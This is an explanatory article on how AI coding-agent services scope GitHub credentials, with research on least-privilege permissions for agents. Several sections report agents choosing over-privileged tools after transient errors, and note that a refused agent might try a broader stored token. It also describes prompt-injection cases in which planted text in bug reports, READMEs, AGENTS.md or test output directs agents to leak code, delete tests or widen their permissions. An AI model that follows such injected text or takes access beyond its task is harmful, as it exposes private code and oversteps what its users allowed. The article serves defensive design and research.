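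The theory starts with a measure of how far apart two permissions are. Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree. The distance between permissions on two different resources is F × 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources and F is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. The distance is zero for two permissions on the same resource.

In such a tree, the 400-repository company is at the top, its departments are one level down, and the repositories are below them. For two repositories in different departments, D is 0 and the distance is at least 0.5. Within a department, D is 1 and the distance is at least 0.125. Under Parisel's proposal, each company sets a maximum distance between any two things an agent may do. A maximum of 0.4 would rule out the broad token, which spans departments, and allow the session token, whose permissions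 all concern one repository and so have a distance of zero.

The distance doesn't distinguish reading from writing, as Parisel acknowledges, so a token that could rewrite the payment code would also score zero. The difference appears in the next part of the theory, a graph of influence between agents. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two communicate directly. The graph includes the link only if the permissions involved are far enough apart to pass a threshold the company chooses. An agent's effective autonomy is its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can reach through these links.

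Much of this doesn't apply in the one-repository case. The payment session can't write to any repository, so it can't influence another agent by changing code. It doesn't approve anybody's access, so it can't act as a gatekeeper. Parisel's worked example includes a similar agent that can only read one compliance bulletin, and he finds no problem with it. His objections to least privilege are sound in general, but they don't count against a read-only session that reports to a person.

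Quite small changes can extend a session's effective autonomy beyond what its token permits. Suppose the company passes the agent's explanation to a second agent that fixes the code and can write to repositories in several departments. Parisel counts direct communication as influence in both directions, because even a reply can carry injected text. The payment session's effective autonomy would then include everything the second agent can do, although its token has not changed. If the company automatically accepts proposed changes that a read-only agent approves, that agent is a gatekeeper even though it has no permission to write code. A shared package cache would also create a link if one session could store a package there that others later install.

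The theory also misses part of what reach includes, because it works from a list of each agent's permitted actions, and a forgotten token in the payment history isn't on the list unless somebody already knows about it. It doesn't represent time either, so a permission that lasts an hour counts the same as one that lasts a year. Parisel tests the theory only on an invented company, which shows how the calculation works but not how often the links it flags would lead to harm. He offers it as a complement to least privilege, not a replacement. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) similarly uses the argument to supplement systems that check an agent's actions one at a time.

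### Closing the channels and removing the secrets

Most of these limits depend on two conditions that an operator can try to change: data can leave the session, and the repository contains working credentials.

If nothing can leave the sandbox, an attacker gains nothing by copying the payment code. A malicious package can't send out the token or combine what it reads across sessions. A cloud key in the code is also useless inside the sandbox, because the sandbox can't connect to the cloud service.

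GitHub is the exception, because the agent has to connect to it to copy the repository. Even if the sandbox can reach only GitHub, a forgotten personal access token in the payment repository's history still works there. An attacker's program could use it to change other repositories or post the payment code in a public one. The operator can avoid this by having a trusted component outside the sandbox copy the repository in, so that the sandbox needs neither a repository credential nor a connection to GitHub. That component would also have to copy in the packages the test depends on.

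Keeping credentials away from an agent is not generally a complete defence. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that an agent without any secret can still request a destructive operation it has permission to perform. The read-only limit helps here because the trusted component could not perform destructive operations on the agent's behalf.

Some channels have to stay open. The agent has to deliver its answer, and if the language model runs on another company's servers, whatever the agent reads goes there.

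Once the company removes the secrets, the payment code and any customer data in its test files can still leak, but the leak no longer gives access to other systems, and read access can't become write access through a stored credential. Deleting passwords from the current files isn't enough. The company has to revoke them, because the session token can read the history. In its own clean-up, which took nine months, GitHub revoked secrets wherever possible and then decided case by case whether rewriting the history was worth the disruption.

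It is also hard to know whether all secrets have been removed from a repository. *RiskHarvester* (2025) cites a comparison of nine scanning tools, which missed between 14% and 99% of the secrets in a repository. Repositories that use a dedicated secrets manager can still leak secrets. In 2024, GitGuardian found a leaked secret in 5.1% of 2,584 public repositories that used one.

If a company did both, the problems of copying, expiry, pooled sessions and stored credentials would largely disappear. Parisel's links between agents would largely disappear too, if the company also closed the channels between them. The agent's answers would remain a risk. An injected instruction could still lead the agent to tell the developer that the payment test is obsolete, and she might delete it with her own rights. The contractor could still learn about payroll from an agent allowed to read it. The issuing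 service would also still hold the private key.

In such a company, limiting a token to one repository would matter less against outsiders, but the two measures are easier to get right for one repository than for 400. Suppose a clean-up has a 99% chance of removing every working secret from each repository, again independently. An agent that can read one repository then has a 1% chance of finding a secret the clean-up missed, while an agent that can read all 400 has a chance of over 98%.

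## How agent services give out access today

Several companies run coding agents in the cloud, and their documentation describes which repositories a session can reach and what credential it uses. The documentation describes how each company intends its service to behave, and users sometimes find that the service works differently.

### Ellipsis and its session tokens

Ellipsis, which runs coding agents in sandboxes, documents a token very similar to the session token for the failing payment test. According to Ellipsis' *Permissions*, the service obtains a new GitHub token from the customer's installation each time a sandbox starts. The token lasts an hour, covers only the repositories in that sandbox, and is not shared between sessions.

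By default, the token carries all of the installation's permissions on those repositories, so if the company lets the app write code, an agent that only has to explain a test could also rewrite it. The customer can narrow the token in the agent's configuration file by listing individual permissions or choosing `read_only`. The `read_only` setting always gives read access to code, metadata, issues (bug reports and other tasks) and pull requests (proposed changes that people can discuss before accepting them).

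That is slightly more access than the payment test needs, and issues can contain pasted passwords or injected instructions. A customer could exclude issues and pull requests by listing permissions individually, but one fixed setting is hard to get wrong. Colleagues can also review it along with the code because the configuration file is in Git.

Another agent in Ellipsis' documentation keeps pull request descriptions up to date. It needs to read code and write descriptions, so its token has `contents: read` and `pull_requests: write`. If anything in the sandbox tries to push a code change, GitHub rejects the push, so the limit doesn't depend on Ellipsis detecting the attempt.

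Ellipsis describes the token's scope as "the agent's blast radius", meaning the damage the agent could do. The scope can understate that damage, as Ellipsis's own example of a documentation agent shows. The agent reads a program's code in one repository and writes about it in another. Before the agent starts, Ellipsis copies both repositories into the sandbox, using a separate credential that never enters the sandbox. The token covers only the documentation repository, so the agent can't use it to change the program's code, but it can still read the copy on disk.

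The agent could also copy the program's code into the documentation repository, which it can write to. If the documentation is public, that would publish the code. A customer who wants to keep a repository from the agent therefore has to leave it out of both the sandbox and the token.

Ellipsis copies the code in advance, so the payment agent wouldn't need a token, but Ellipsis still puts one in the sandbox. Ellipsis says the token "dies with the sandbox" but doesn't explain whether it revokes the token or only deletes the sandbox's copy. If it only deletes the copy, a stolen token would still work until it expired.

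### Hiding a token does not narrow it

Other services keep the real token out of the sandbox. The sandbox sends its requests to a proxy, an intermediate server that adds the token and forwards them to GitHub. A malicious package in the sandbox can't steal the token, but it can send requests through the proxy and use whatever rights the token has.

In *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, Schmid (2026) sets up such a proxy for agents that run on Google's Gemini service. The sandbox contains a dummy token, because GitHub's command-line tool won't start without one. When the agent contacts GitHub, the proxy replaces the dummy with the developer's personal access token. GitHub then treats the request as the developer's own, and the example agent reports that it is logged in as Schmid.

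Schmid recommends a fine-grained token for selected repositories, with permission to read and write code, issues and pull requests. The proxy's rules in the example specify only the destination, so the proxy attaches the token to any request to GitHub, whether the request reads a file or overwrites it. An injected instruction could make the agent change code in any selected repository, even though the agent never sees the token. One example agent is a code reviewer that summarises a pull request, so it doesn't need permission to change code.

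The example also lets the sandbox connect to every other address on the internet, though Schmid notes that developers can restrict this. Unless they do, a misled agent could fetch private code through the proxy and send it anywhere. Hiding the token does prevent an attacker from stealing it for use after the session, which matters more for a long-lived personal access token than for a session token.

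Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, connects to GitHub through a proxy in cloud sessions on Anthropic's machines. The sandbox holds a short-lived credential for the proxy, and the real GitHub credential stays on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic says the proxy accepts GitHub API requests (structured requests from software) only for repositories attached to the session. It also rejects attempts to delete branches or to push anything other than a branch.

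The proxy blocks all requests to GraphQL, one of GitHub's two interfaces for software, whatever credential they carry. Requests to the other interface normally include the repository's name in the address. GraphQL requests all go to one address and put the details in the message, which is harder for a proxy to check. That may be why Anthropic blocks them.

These checks give the agent narrower access than the real credential allows, but Anthropic enforces that limit, not GitHub. If the proxy wrongly let a request through, GitHub would allow anything the real credential permits. A narrow token behind a proxy would be safer, because the agent could exceed its limits only if both GitHub and the proxy failed. Companies that run Claude Code sessions on their own machines can set this up, since their options include per-session credentials and Anthropic's proxy.

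Anthropic's proxy restricts access to public code more than a session token does. GitHub App credentials don't limit access to public repositories, as *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* points out. The proxy blocks archive downloads of unattached repositories, even public ones, but a session can still fetch individual public files from another address if its network settings allow it.

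Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* said the proxy checked, for example, that the agent pushed only to the configured branch. Anthropic's current documentation says the proxy doesn't limit which branches a push can update, and tells customers to use GitHub's branch protection rules. Its security documentation adds that those rules won't stop a session if the GitHub access the user connected can bypass them. A company that relied on the earlier description could leave its main branch less protected than it thinks.

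A proxy can also make access read-only. In an example from NVIDIA, Claude Code tries to write a file to a repository, and the proxy blocks the request before it reaches GitHub. The proxy's policy allows requests to read data through GitHub's API and denies requests to create, change or delete it. A company could use such a policy to keep the payment agent from changing code even if the token behind the proxy had write access. The policy would have to cover every route to GitHub, including Git's own commands.

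### How a read-only agent delivers its work

A read-only agent can explain a failing test to the developer, but it can't post the explanation on GitHub. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents as automated jobs, gives the agent read-only permissions by default and uses a separate job to make changes. The workflow's author declares which kinds of change the agent may request.

For the payment test, the relevant part of the configuration could be:

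```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
```

The agent reads the code and writes a comment, and the second job posts it. If someone injects an instruction to delete the test, the agent has no permission to do so, and the workflow hasn't declared that kind of change. GitHub says the separation also leaves an audit trail and allows for an approval step, though it requires one extra job.

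The second job still posts text that the agent chose. GitHub says it sanitises this text, but sanitising can't ensure that the explanation is true. A misled agent could also include private code in a comment if the workflow let it comment somewhere more people can read.

Two write permissions don't go through this extra job. The first, `copilot-requests: write`, lets the workflow use GitHub's AI models. The second, `id-token: write`, lets it request a short-lived token that proves its identity to a cloud provider such as Amazon. As GitHub notes, the second permission gives no ability to change the repository, but GitHub's example uses it to deploy software to Amazon's cloud. An agent that can only read code on GitHub may therefore have considerable power elsewhere, depending on what the cloud provider's settings allow the workflow to do.

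Until recently, GitHub's agentic workflows also needed a stored personal access token. On June 11, 2026, GitHub announced in *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* that they could instead use the token built into GitHub Actions, its service for automated jobs. GitHub said this removes the operational and security risks of managing long-lived tokens at scale.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which changes code in response to requests, seems to separate reading from writing in a similar way. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* says the agent's sandbox has read-only access to the repository. GitHub says the agent can push to only one branch and can't run `git push` itself. These descriptions suggest that a component outside the sandbox pushes the changes.

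Copilot's changes arrive as a draft pull request, which a human has to review and merge. The person who asked for the change can't approve it. Only people with write access to a repository can start Copilot there, and it never receives comments from anyone else. These limits keep the contractor from using Copilot in the payroll repository to learn about bonuses, and give strangers fewer ways to inject instructions.

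According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, its coding agent, Codex, works on a copy of the code in a container, a type of sandbox, and returns its answer with a list of changes. The user then decides whether to open a pull request. Before the agent starts, Codex removes any secrets the user has stored. The agent has no internet access by default while it works.

OpenAI's *Deploying Codex in Higher Education* (2026) says that Codex uses "short-lived, least-privilege GitHub App installation tokens". Neither guide explains which permissions those tokens carry or whether they enter the container. For GitHub Enterprise, the customer registers its own GitHub App and gives ChatGPT the private key, which ChatGPT uses to obtain installation tokens. OpenAI then runs the issuing service, and the customer has to trust OpenAI with the long-lived key.

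### When the token is too narrow

A token can also have too few permissions for the job. This happened to users of Cursor, a company whose cloud agents run in virtual machines. Cursor's page titled *GitHub* lists access to issues among the permissions its app requests, and GitHub's settings page showed customers that the app could read and write issues.

The forum thread *Cloud Agent gh/git token missing issues:write despite GitHub App being granted Issues* describes a June 2026 test of the agent's token from inside a session. It was an installation token, stored in the repository's Git settings. It could read repository data and push a new branch, but GitHub returned a 403 error when the agent tried to open an issue or comment on one.

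A staff member explained the gap to Heise in another thread, *Cursor GitHub App Does Not Have Issue View or Create Permissions*. The app requests broad permissions, but Cursor gives the sandbox a narrower token. Staff hadn't yet decided whether to add the missing permission or remove it from the documentation. GitHub enforced the token's limits as designed, but the permissions Cursor chose didn't suit these users' tasks.

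The suggested workaround could be worse for security than the original problem. In the first thread, staff said some users had added a `GH_TOKEN` with the `repo` scope to their agent settings. That scope belongs to classic personal access tokens, so a developer with access to ninety repositories could give the agent access to all ninety just to let it comment on one bug.

A reply in *Cursor GH app doesn't seem to have the correct permissions* more carefully recommends a personal access token with only issue and pull request permissions, limited to the repositories needed. But its example token begins with `ghp_`, the prefix for classic tokens, which grant broader access. GitHub's command-line tool then uses this personal token instead of the session's narrower one.

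Cursor can hide such a token from the language model. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* says that Cursor removes the values of "Runtime Secrets" from the agent's transcript and tool output. But these secrets are still environment variables, so a malicious package in the sandbox can read them. Cursor also keeps code hosts reachable in its strictest network mode, so the package could use a stolen GitHub token from inside the sandbox.

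Some Codex users have done much the same thing. The first post in *How to set up git and GitHub CLI (gh) for Codex Web*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, includes a script that gives a personal token to GitHub's command-line tool while Codex prepares the container. The tool saves the login, so the agent can still use it after Codex removes the original secret.

Other people's sessions may also receive that login. According to OpenAI, Codex stores a prepared container for up to 12 hours, and for business customers, everyone with access to the environment shares it. If the container includes the saved login, a colleague's agent could act on GitHub as the developer who supplied it. One person in the thread objected that a personal token would let the rest of the organisation "use as me".

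Several others thanked the author, including one who had spent six hours looking for a solution. People who run into trouble are more likely to post on forums, so these threads don't show how common the workaround is. But they do show that when a company blocks a permission its agents need, this can lead some developers to supply a broader credential themselves.

### Selected repositories or all of them

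Before any session starts, someone has to decide which repositories the service's app can reach. Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions* explains this choice for Vibe Code Web, the French AI company's cloud agent. It suggests granting access to selected repositories if customers want the agent to work only on those, and to all repositories if they trust it across the account and want new ones to be available automatically. It advises granting the narrowest access that fits the work. An organisation's owner may have to approve the app's installation before anyone can use it.

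Administrators might still choose all repositories to avoid delaying developers. According to Mistral's troubleshooting guide, if a repository is missing from the list, the user has to check whether the installation includes it. Someone with authority may then have to add it, even if the developer only wants a test explained.

OpenAI's *Admin Setup* says that a company typically installs the connector on its main organisation, and that a GitHub administrator may need to approve the repositories. OpenAI tells universities to allow only the repositories they need for the rollout.

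A team using Cursor can share its installation with another team in the same company, which lets the second team use every repository on it. According to Cursor's *Security overview*, each user also connects a GitHub account, and an agent can reach only the repositories that the user who started it could already reach. A contractor on the second team who didn't already have access to the payroll code, for example, wouldn't get it through the shared installation.

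Mistral gets a similar result from GitHub itself. Its agent reads and writes code with a user access token, so even a broad installation gives each session at most the access its user already has, though that can still be far more than the task needs.

GitHub lets owners opt individual repositories out of Copilot's cloud agent, and Cursor offers a blocklist for the same purpose. Both rely on somebody remembering the sensitive repositories. If an administrator instead selects which repositories an installation can access, forgetting one causes an inconvenience rather than an exposure.

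Copilot needs separate permission to access private packages. If the payment code depends on a private library, Copilot has to install that library before running the test. GitHub advises giving the repository's built-in token access to the package, which it considers safer than a long-lived personal token with permissions across the organisation.

An administrator can't always keep a repository's code out of cloud sessions by leaving it out of the GitHub app's installation. When a developer starts a Claude Code cloud session from the command line and the app isn't installed on the repository, Anthropic's software bundles the developer's local copy and uploads it. A full bundle includes the history of every branch, plus uncommitted changes to files that Git tracks. On Macs and Linux machines, the software leaves out uncommitted changes to files with names that suggest passwords or keys, but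 it includes any version of those files already in the history.

### The services side by side

If a service specifies its token type but not the lifetime, the table uses GitHub's standard lifetime, which is one hour for installation tokens and eight hours for user access tokens. "Not given" means that the information isn't in the service's security or setup guides.

| Service | Repositories | Write access | Token lifetime | Does the GitHub token enter the sandbox? |
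|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsis | Those in the sandbox, unless the customer narrows the token | Everything the installation allows, unless the customer narrows it | 1 hour | Yes |
| Claude Code cloud sessions (Anthropic) | Those attached to the session | Pushes to branches | Not given for the real token | No, only a session credential for the proxy |
| Gemini managed agents (Schmid's example) | Those the developer selects for the personal token | Code, issues and pull requests | Set by the developer | No |
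| GitHub Agentic Workflows (GitHub) | The workflow's own repository | None by default; a separate job makes declared changes | Not given | Not given |
| Copilot cloud agent (GitHub) | The repository it is working on | One branch | Not given | Not given |
| Codex cloud (OpenAI) | Those connected to Codex | User opens a pull request from the agent's changes | 1 hour | Not given |
| Cursor cloud agents (Cursor) | Those that both the app and the user can reach | Pushes to branches | 1 hour | Yes, according to a user's test |
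| Vibe Code Web (Mistral) | Those that both the app and the user can reach | Code and pull requests | 8 hours | Not given |

Ellipsis and GitHub Agentic Workflows come closest to the token in the payment example. Agentic Workflows is read-only by default, while an Ellipsis customer has to choose that setting. Most of the other services are designed for agents that change code, which many customers want. They rely more on draft pull requests and human review, which protect the main version of the code but don't stop an agent from leaking what it reads.

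The services' copies of the code can also last much longer than the tokens. Cursor saves snapshots of its virtual machines, including the code, so that agents can resume quickly. It deletes a snapshot after 90 days without use, but each use restarts the 90 days, and customers can't delete one on demand.

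## Experiments on fitting permissions to the task

A person or a program has to choose a session's permissions before it starts. The developer with the failing payment test makes this easy by naming the repository. If she had written only "some invoices are a cent too high", the issuing service would have had to infer that the task involved the payment code and perhaps the shared library that does the rounding.

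The service can over-grant, giving a task a right it doesn't need, or under-grant, withholding one it does need, as happened to Cursor's customers. Researchers have started to measure both mistakes, mostly with invented tasks and with permissions for tools instead of repositories.

### Choosing rights from the task's wording

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan published 600 tasks with known answers for measuring how often software chooses the wrong permissions. The tasks are set in an invented company with six departments. A language model wrote them and labelled each with the smallest set of permissions it requires under the company's written policy. An independent expert's labels agreed almost perfectly with the model's (Cohen's kappa of 0.967, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

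There are 15 permissions, such as reading a database, reading the internal wiki, making web requests and sending email outside the company. Noyan sorts them into three risk tiers and gives each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1, from the highest tier to the lowest. Four permissions are in the highest tier, eight in the middle and three in the lowest, so an agent with all 15 has a total weight of 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31.

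Noyan trained a classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The classifier uses a task's description to estimate how likely the task is to need each permission. A high-risk permission requires more confidence than a low-risk one. Noyan compared this approach with an agent that always has all 15 permissions, and with role limits, which give every agent in a department all the permissions that department may use.

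| Limits in force | Average weight removed, out of 31 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Role limits | 8.65 | 27.9% |
| Task classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% |
| Both | 26.15 | 84.4% |

Noyan attributes the gap between 27.9% and 84.4% to assigning rights by role. Some gap was inevitable, but this one is large because the classifier removed 78% of the exposure that role limits left in place.

However, the share removed also counts permissions the task needed. Adding role limits to the classifier improved the score by 0.2 percentage points, entirely because two tasks lost a permission they needed.

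The score can be misleading on its own, as a small example shows. An agent has to summarise the refund rules on the company's wiki, so it needs only permission to read the wiki. In this example, that permission is in the middle tier, with a weight of 2, and permission to read the database is in the highest tier, with a weight of 3.

| What the agent receives | Error | Unneeded weight | Removed from the full 31 |
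|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | None | 0 | 29 (94%) |
| Wiki and database | Over-grant | 3 | 26 (84%) |
| Nothing | Under-grant | 0 | 31 (100%) |
| Database | Both | 3 | 28 (90%) |

The agent with no permissions gets the best score, and the agent that can read only the database scores higher than the one that can read both sources. Of these three, only the agent that can read both would finish the job.

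### How often the choice was wrong

Noyan therefore reports the errors separately. The classifier is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters. Fine-tuning took about fourteen minutes on one graphics processor. Noyan compared the classifier with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model from Anthropic, and gave Haiku the list of permissions and six worked examples.

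| | Fine-tuned classifier | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given a permission they didn't need | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks denied a permission they needed | 21% | 11% |
| Average weight of unneeded permissions | 0.63 | 1.12 |

The 84.4% figure comes from a slightly stricter setting of the classifier. At that setting it also denied a needed permission in 21% of tasks, or 23% once Noyan added the role limits.

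Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use: fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and average precision (the share of granted permissions that tasks needed) had to be at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. Haiku's most generous setting still blocked 10% of tasks, and its precision fell to 0.70.

In a company that starts 300 sessions an hour, the classifier's under-grant rate of 21% would leave 63 sessions an hour without access they need, and Haiku's rate of 11% would leave 33. These rates are uncertain because the test had only 100 tasks. The 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 30% for the classifier and about 6% to 19% for Haiku. On a larger test, Haiku's rate might be within the 10% limit or well above it.

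Noyan thinks finer permissions would now help more than a better classifier. Permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of the over-grants. It covers harmless and sensitive records, so even a perfect classifier would have to grant access to both. GitHub's `contents` permission is similarly coarse, since it also gives access to a repository's whole history.

When Noyan used a fixed list instead of the classifier to decide which tasks could send external email, the under-grant rate fell from 21% to 18%. Similarly, an agent service could let the developer pick the repository from a menu, so that a model doesn't have to infer it from her request.

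### When an attacker writes the task

The classifier cannot tell whether a description is honest. For example, a service might start a session for each new bug report, and a stranger might report that the payment test fails because the production scripts and the customer database round differently. The report asks the agent to compare all three. A classifier working as designed would grant access to all three, because the task as written requires it. Noyan acknowledges that it "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description".

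This attack succeeds before the agent reads any files. GitHub would enforce the token's limits correctly, but the stranger would already have widened them.

All 600 of Noyan's tasks are legitimate, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such an attack would work. If an attacker did get past the classifier, the role limits would still apply, and so would three rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests. The experiment partly tests these remaining protections. In three of the six departments, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weight that the role limits allowed. They also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one half of a banned combination, but the department's limits included the other half.

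Surapani and colleagues describe a related problem in which the model that receives the rights also writes the policy that grants them. An attacker who manipulates the model's prompt can then use the authorisation process to obtain more rights. Noyan avoids this by keeping the classifier separate from the agent, but the classifier still reads text that an attacker may have written. A service can reduce the risk by granting access only to the repository the developer selected, even if a bug report names another.

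### Paying for extra rights

An agent could also start with very little access and request more as it works. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose charging the agent for each extra right. They haven't tested the proposal on an agent. Their figures come from a short simulation with values chosen to illustrate the method.

The agent's owner sets a small baseline of free rights and an outer limit that the agent can't exceed. Between the two, the agent leases rights from a budget that refills over time. Each minute of access uses 1 unit for reading a repository, 3 for writing and 9 for administrative control. These rates are multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of three things that the session already has: untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. The multiplier is 1.5 with one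 of them and 3 with two, and the issuing service always refuses the third. Giving a right back doesn't reset φ, because the agent may still retain what it read.

In the simulation, an agent has to fix a failing build in one of 50 repositories. It has already read public bug reports, which count as untrusted text, so the charge for reading the code is 1.5 units a minute. Writing adds a channel to the outside, so the charge for reading and writing together is (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes, leases write access as well for the next six, and then returns both rights. The total charge is 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request. Leasing both rights for 20 minutes from the start would have come to 240 units.

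An injected instruction directs an agent that is summarising bug reports to collect private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository a minute. The surcharge for repeated requests grows until a ninth request would exceed the agent's budget, and the service refuses its attempt to publish through a pull request. By then the agent has had access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, far longer than it needs to copy them if each takes ten seconds, as the payment repository did. The ban on publishing protects the copies only if the issuing service controls every route the agent could use to send them out. Parkinson and colleagues recognise that a leak can take seconds, and would ban irreversible actions outright or require approval each time.

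They also consider a token much like the one for the payment test. With a classic personal access token, an agent connected to GitHub's tool server can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the token's owner can access. Summarising one repository's bug reports takes two read-only tools. They argue that a read-only token for that repository would have stopped a reported attack of this kind, but that the user's next task might require writing code. This is a good objection to one fixed token, but it matters less for session tokens because the next task gets its own. The problem remains when a task's needs change partway through.

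### What agents do when a tool fails

Elastic least privilege would work best if models chose narrower rights when they could see how much privilege each option carried. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea on eight models, using the 544 scenarios of ToolPrivBench, a public benchmark. Each scenario offers six simulated tools that can all complete the task, three of them more powerful than necessary. For example, an agent can change an employee's manager through the normal personnel form or by writing directly to the database. Each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error on the first call and works on the second, so the agent never needs a more powerful one.

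The researchers added a privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10 to each tool's description, without blocking any tools. Before the change, Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, chose a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in 38.4% of scenarios. With the labels, that fell to 19.1%. But the model usually still used a powerful tool after trying the ordinary ones, so the share of scenarios in which it used one at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%.

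Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same level after a failure. With both, Qwen3.5 used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios, and the share of scenarios it completed without one rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool under any condition, but without labels or the instruction it completed only 19.9% of scenarios, usually because it tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors.

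The temporary errors explain most of this behaviour, at least in the smaller models. Two smaller Qwen models used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios when every tool worked the first time, and in 70.4% and 87.7% with the temporary errors.

This complicates Noyan's preference for a classifier that errs towards denial. Noyan argues that an under-grant gives an attacker nothing to use, which is true of the grant itself. But if GitHub refuses a request and the sandbox also contains a developer's personal token, the agent might try that token next. Some Cursor users supplied a broader token themselves after their agents were refused. The benchmark can't be used to estimate how often coding agents would try another token after a refusal, because its errors were temporary faults in simulated tools, not refusals by a code host.

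Asking the user to approve each extra permission may not help much either. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

### Checking each call

Several systems leave the agent's credential unchanged and check each tool call before it runs. This allows much finer limits than a GitHub token does, but it adds another component that has to work correctly.

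In *Progent* (2025), rules specify which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. A language model can write the rules from the user's request and revise them after a tool returns a result. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a result containing an injected instruction could lead the model to loosen the rules. According to Parkinson and colleagues, Progent tightens its rules automatically but needs approval to loosen them, which helps if the approver reads the approval request. AgenTRIM, a similar system, limits which tools the agent can see at each step.

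The system in *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) arranges permissions in a hierarchy, in which a broad permission includes narrower ones, and picks the smallest set that covers the tool calls a request needs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) objects that *MiniScope* doesn't discuss whether there is only one such set.

A task may well have two correct sets of permissions. To learn who changed the rounding rule, for example, an agent could read either the payment repository's history or the pull request that proposed the change. GitHub has separate permissions for code and pull requests, and neither includes the other. Noyan's labels give only one correct set per task, so a classifier that chose an equally good but unlabelled set would appear to have made both an over-grant and an under-grant. ToolPrivBench avoids this problem by discarding scenarios in which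 it is unclear which tool has more privilege, so its results cover only the clearer choices.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) compares AgentCap with Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to misdirect agents doing office work. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded equally often under both systems, but agents completed more of their tasks under AgentCap. A smaller test compared limits on scope with limits on time and the number of calls. AgentCap restricted the agent to the rights its task required and blocked all three malicious calls. With only a lifetime and a call budget, eight calls got through before the budget ran out. One constructed scenario can't establish a general rate, but the result is consistent with the earlier calculation that a one-hour expiry does little against automated copying.

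### Checking the arguments

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose PAuth in *Beyond OAuth*. PAuth checks the details of every call against the task. They object to OAuth, the standard many websites use to let one service act for a user on another. With OAuth, a user can let an agent transfer money, but can't limit it to transferring exactly $100 to Bob.

With PAuth, the user submits the task in ordinary language, and each service translates it once into a short program specifying which calls to expect. If the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account, Chase expects one payment of that amount. Citi signs a record of the balance, which the agent passes to Chase but can't alter. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but asks the user about one of $101.

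The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping. They wrote 634 calls that departed from those tasks by changing an amount or a recipient, using an unneeded tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped each of the 634 calls to ask the user. It let the agent finish 71 of the 100 tasks in their original wording without asking. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to another document, as in a request to update next month's rent that didn't give the amount. After the researchers filled in those details, PAuth let the agent finish all 100 without asking.

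These results are impressive for tasks a user can fully specify. Translating a task cost each service between $0.002 and $0.038, depending on the model. But the calls were fixed in advance, so the test didn't include an attacker who could study the system and try again. PAuth also requires each service to check calls in this new way, whereas GitHub already enforces the limits of a session token.

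PAuth would probably be a poor fit for debugging the failing payment test. The developer can't list the files the agent should open, because finding the relevant ones is the agent's task. A rule that lets the agent read anything in the payment repository would work, but a session token already provides that.

### CapScope's repair experiment

Of these experiments, the one in *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) is closest to the payment example. Its agents repaired five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test suite. One agent directed the work, a second ran the tests, a third edited the code and a fourth reran the tests.

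The researchers hid an instruction in one of five places: the project's README, an instruction file for agents called AGENTS.md, a reusable prompt file, a code comment, or the test output. The instruction told the agent to run one of the project's utilities or write to one of its files. Either action could be ordinary maintenance, but neither was necessary for the repair.

The CapScope system sets permission limits before any agent reads the project. A separate language model call receives the developer's request and the names of the files, but not their contents, and predicts which files and commands the repair will need. Ordinary software turns that prediction into a fixed upper limit on permissions. Each agent receives only some of the permissions within that limit, so the one that runs the tests can't edit the code. Software outside the model checks every tool call.

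The team compared CapScope with three simpler arrangements, with 75 runs of each.

| Limits on the agents | Runs in which the hidden instruction succeeded | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

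The fixed list made almost no difference because the hidden instructions called for actions that any sensible list would allow. The shared policy helped more, but the repair required editing, so the policy had to let every agent edit. CapScope gave edit permission only to the agent that needed it.

The three attacks that still succeeded all came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues explain that hidden text can influence how the directing agent divides permissions, and that a subtask can receive broader permissions than it needs. In either case, an attack cannot exceed the permission limit set at the start.

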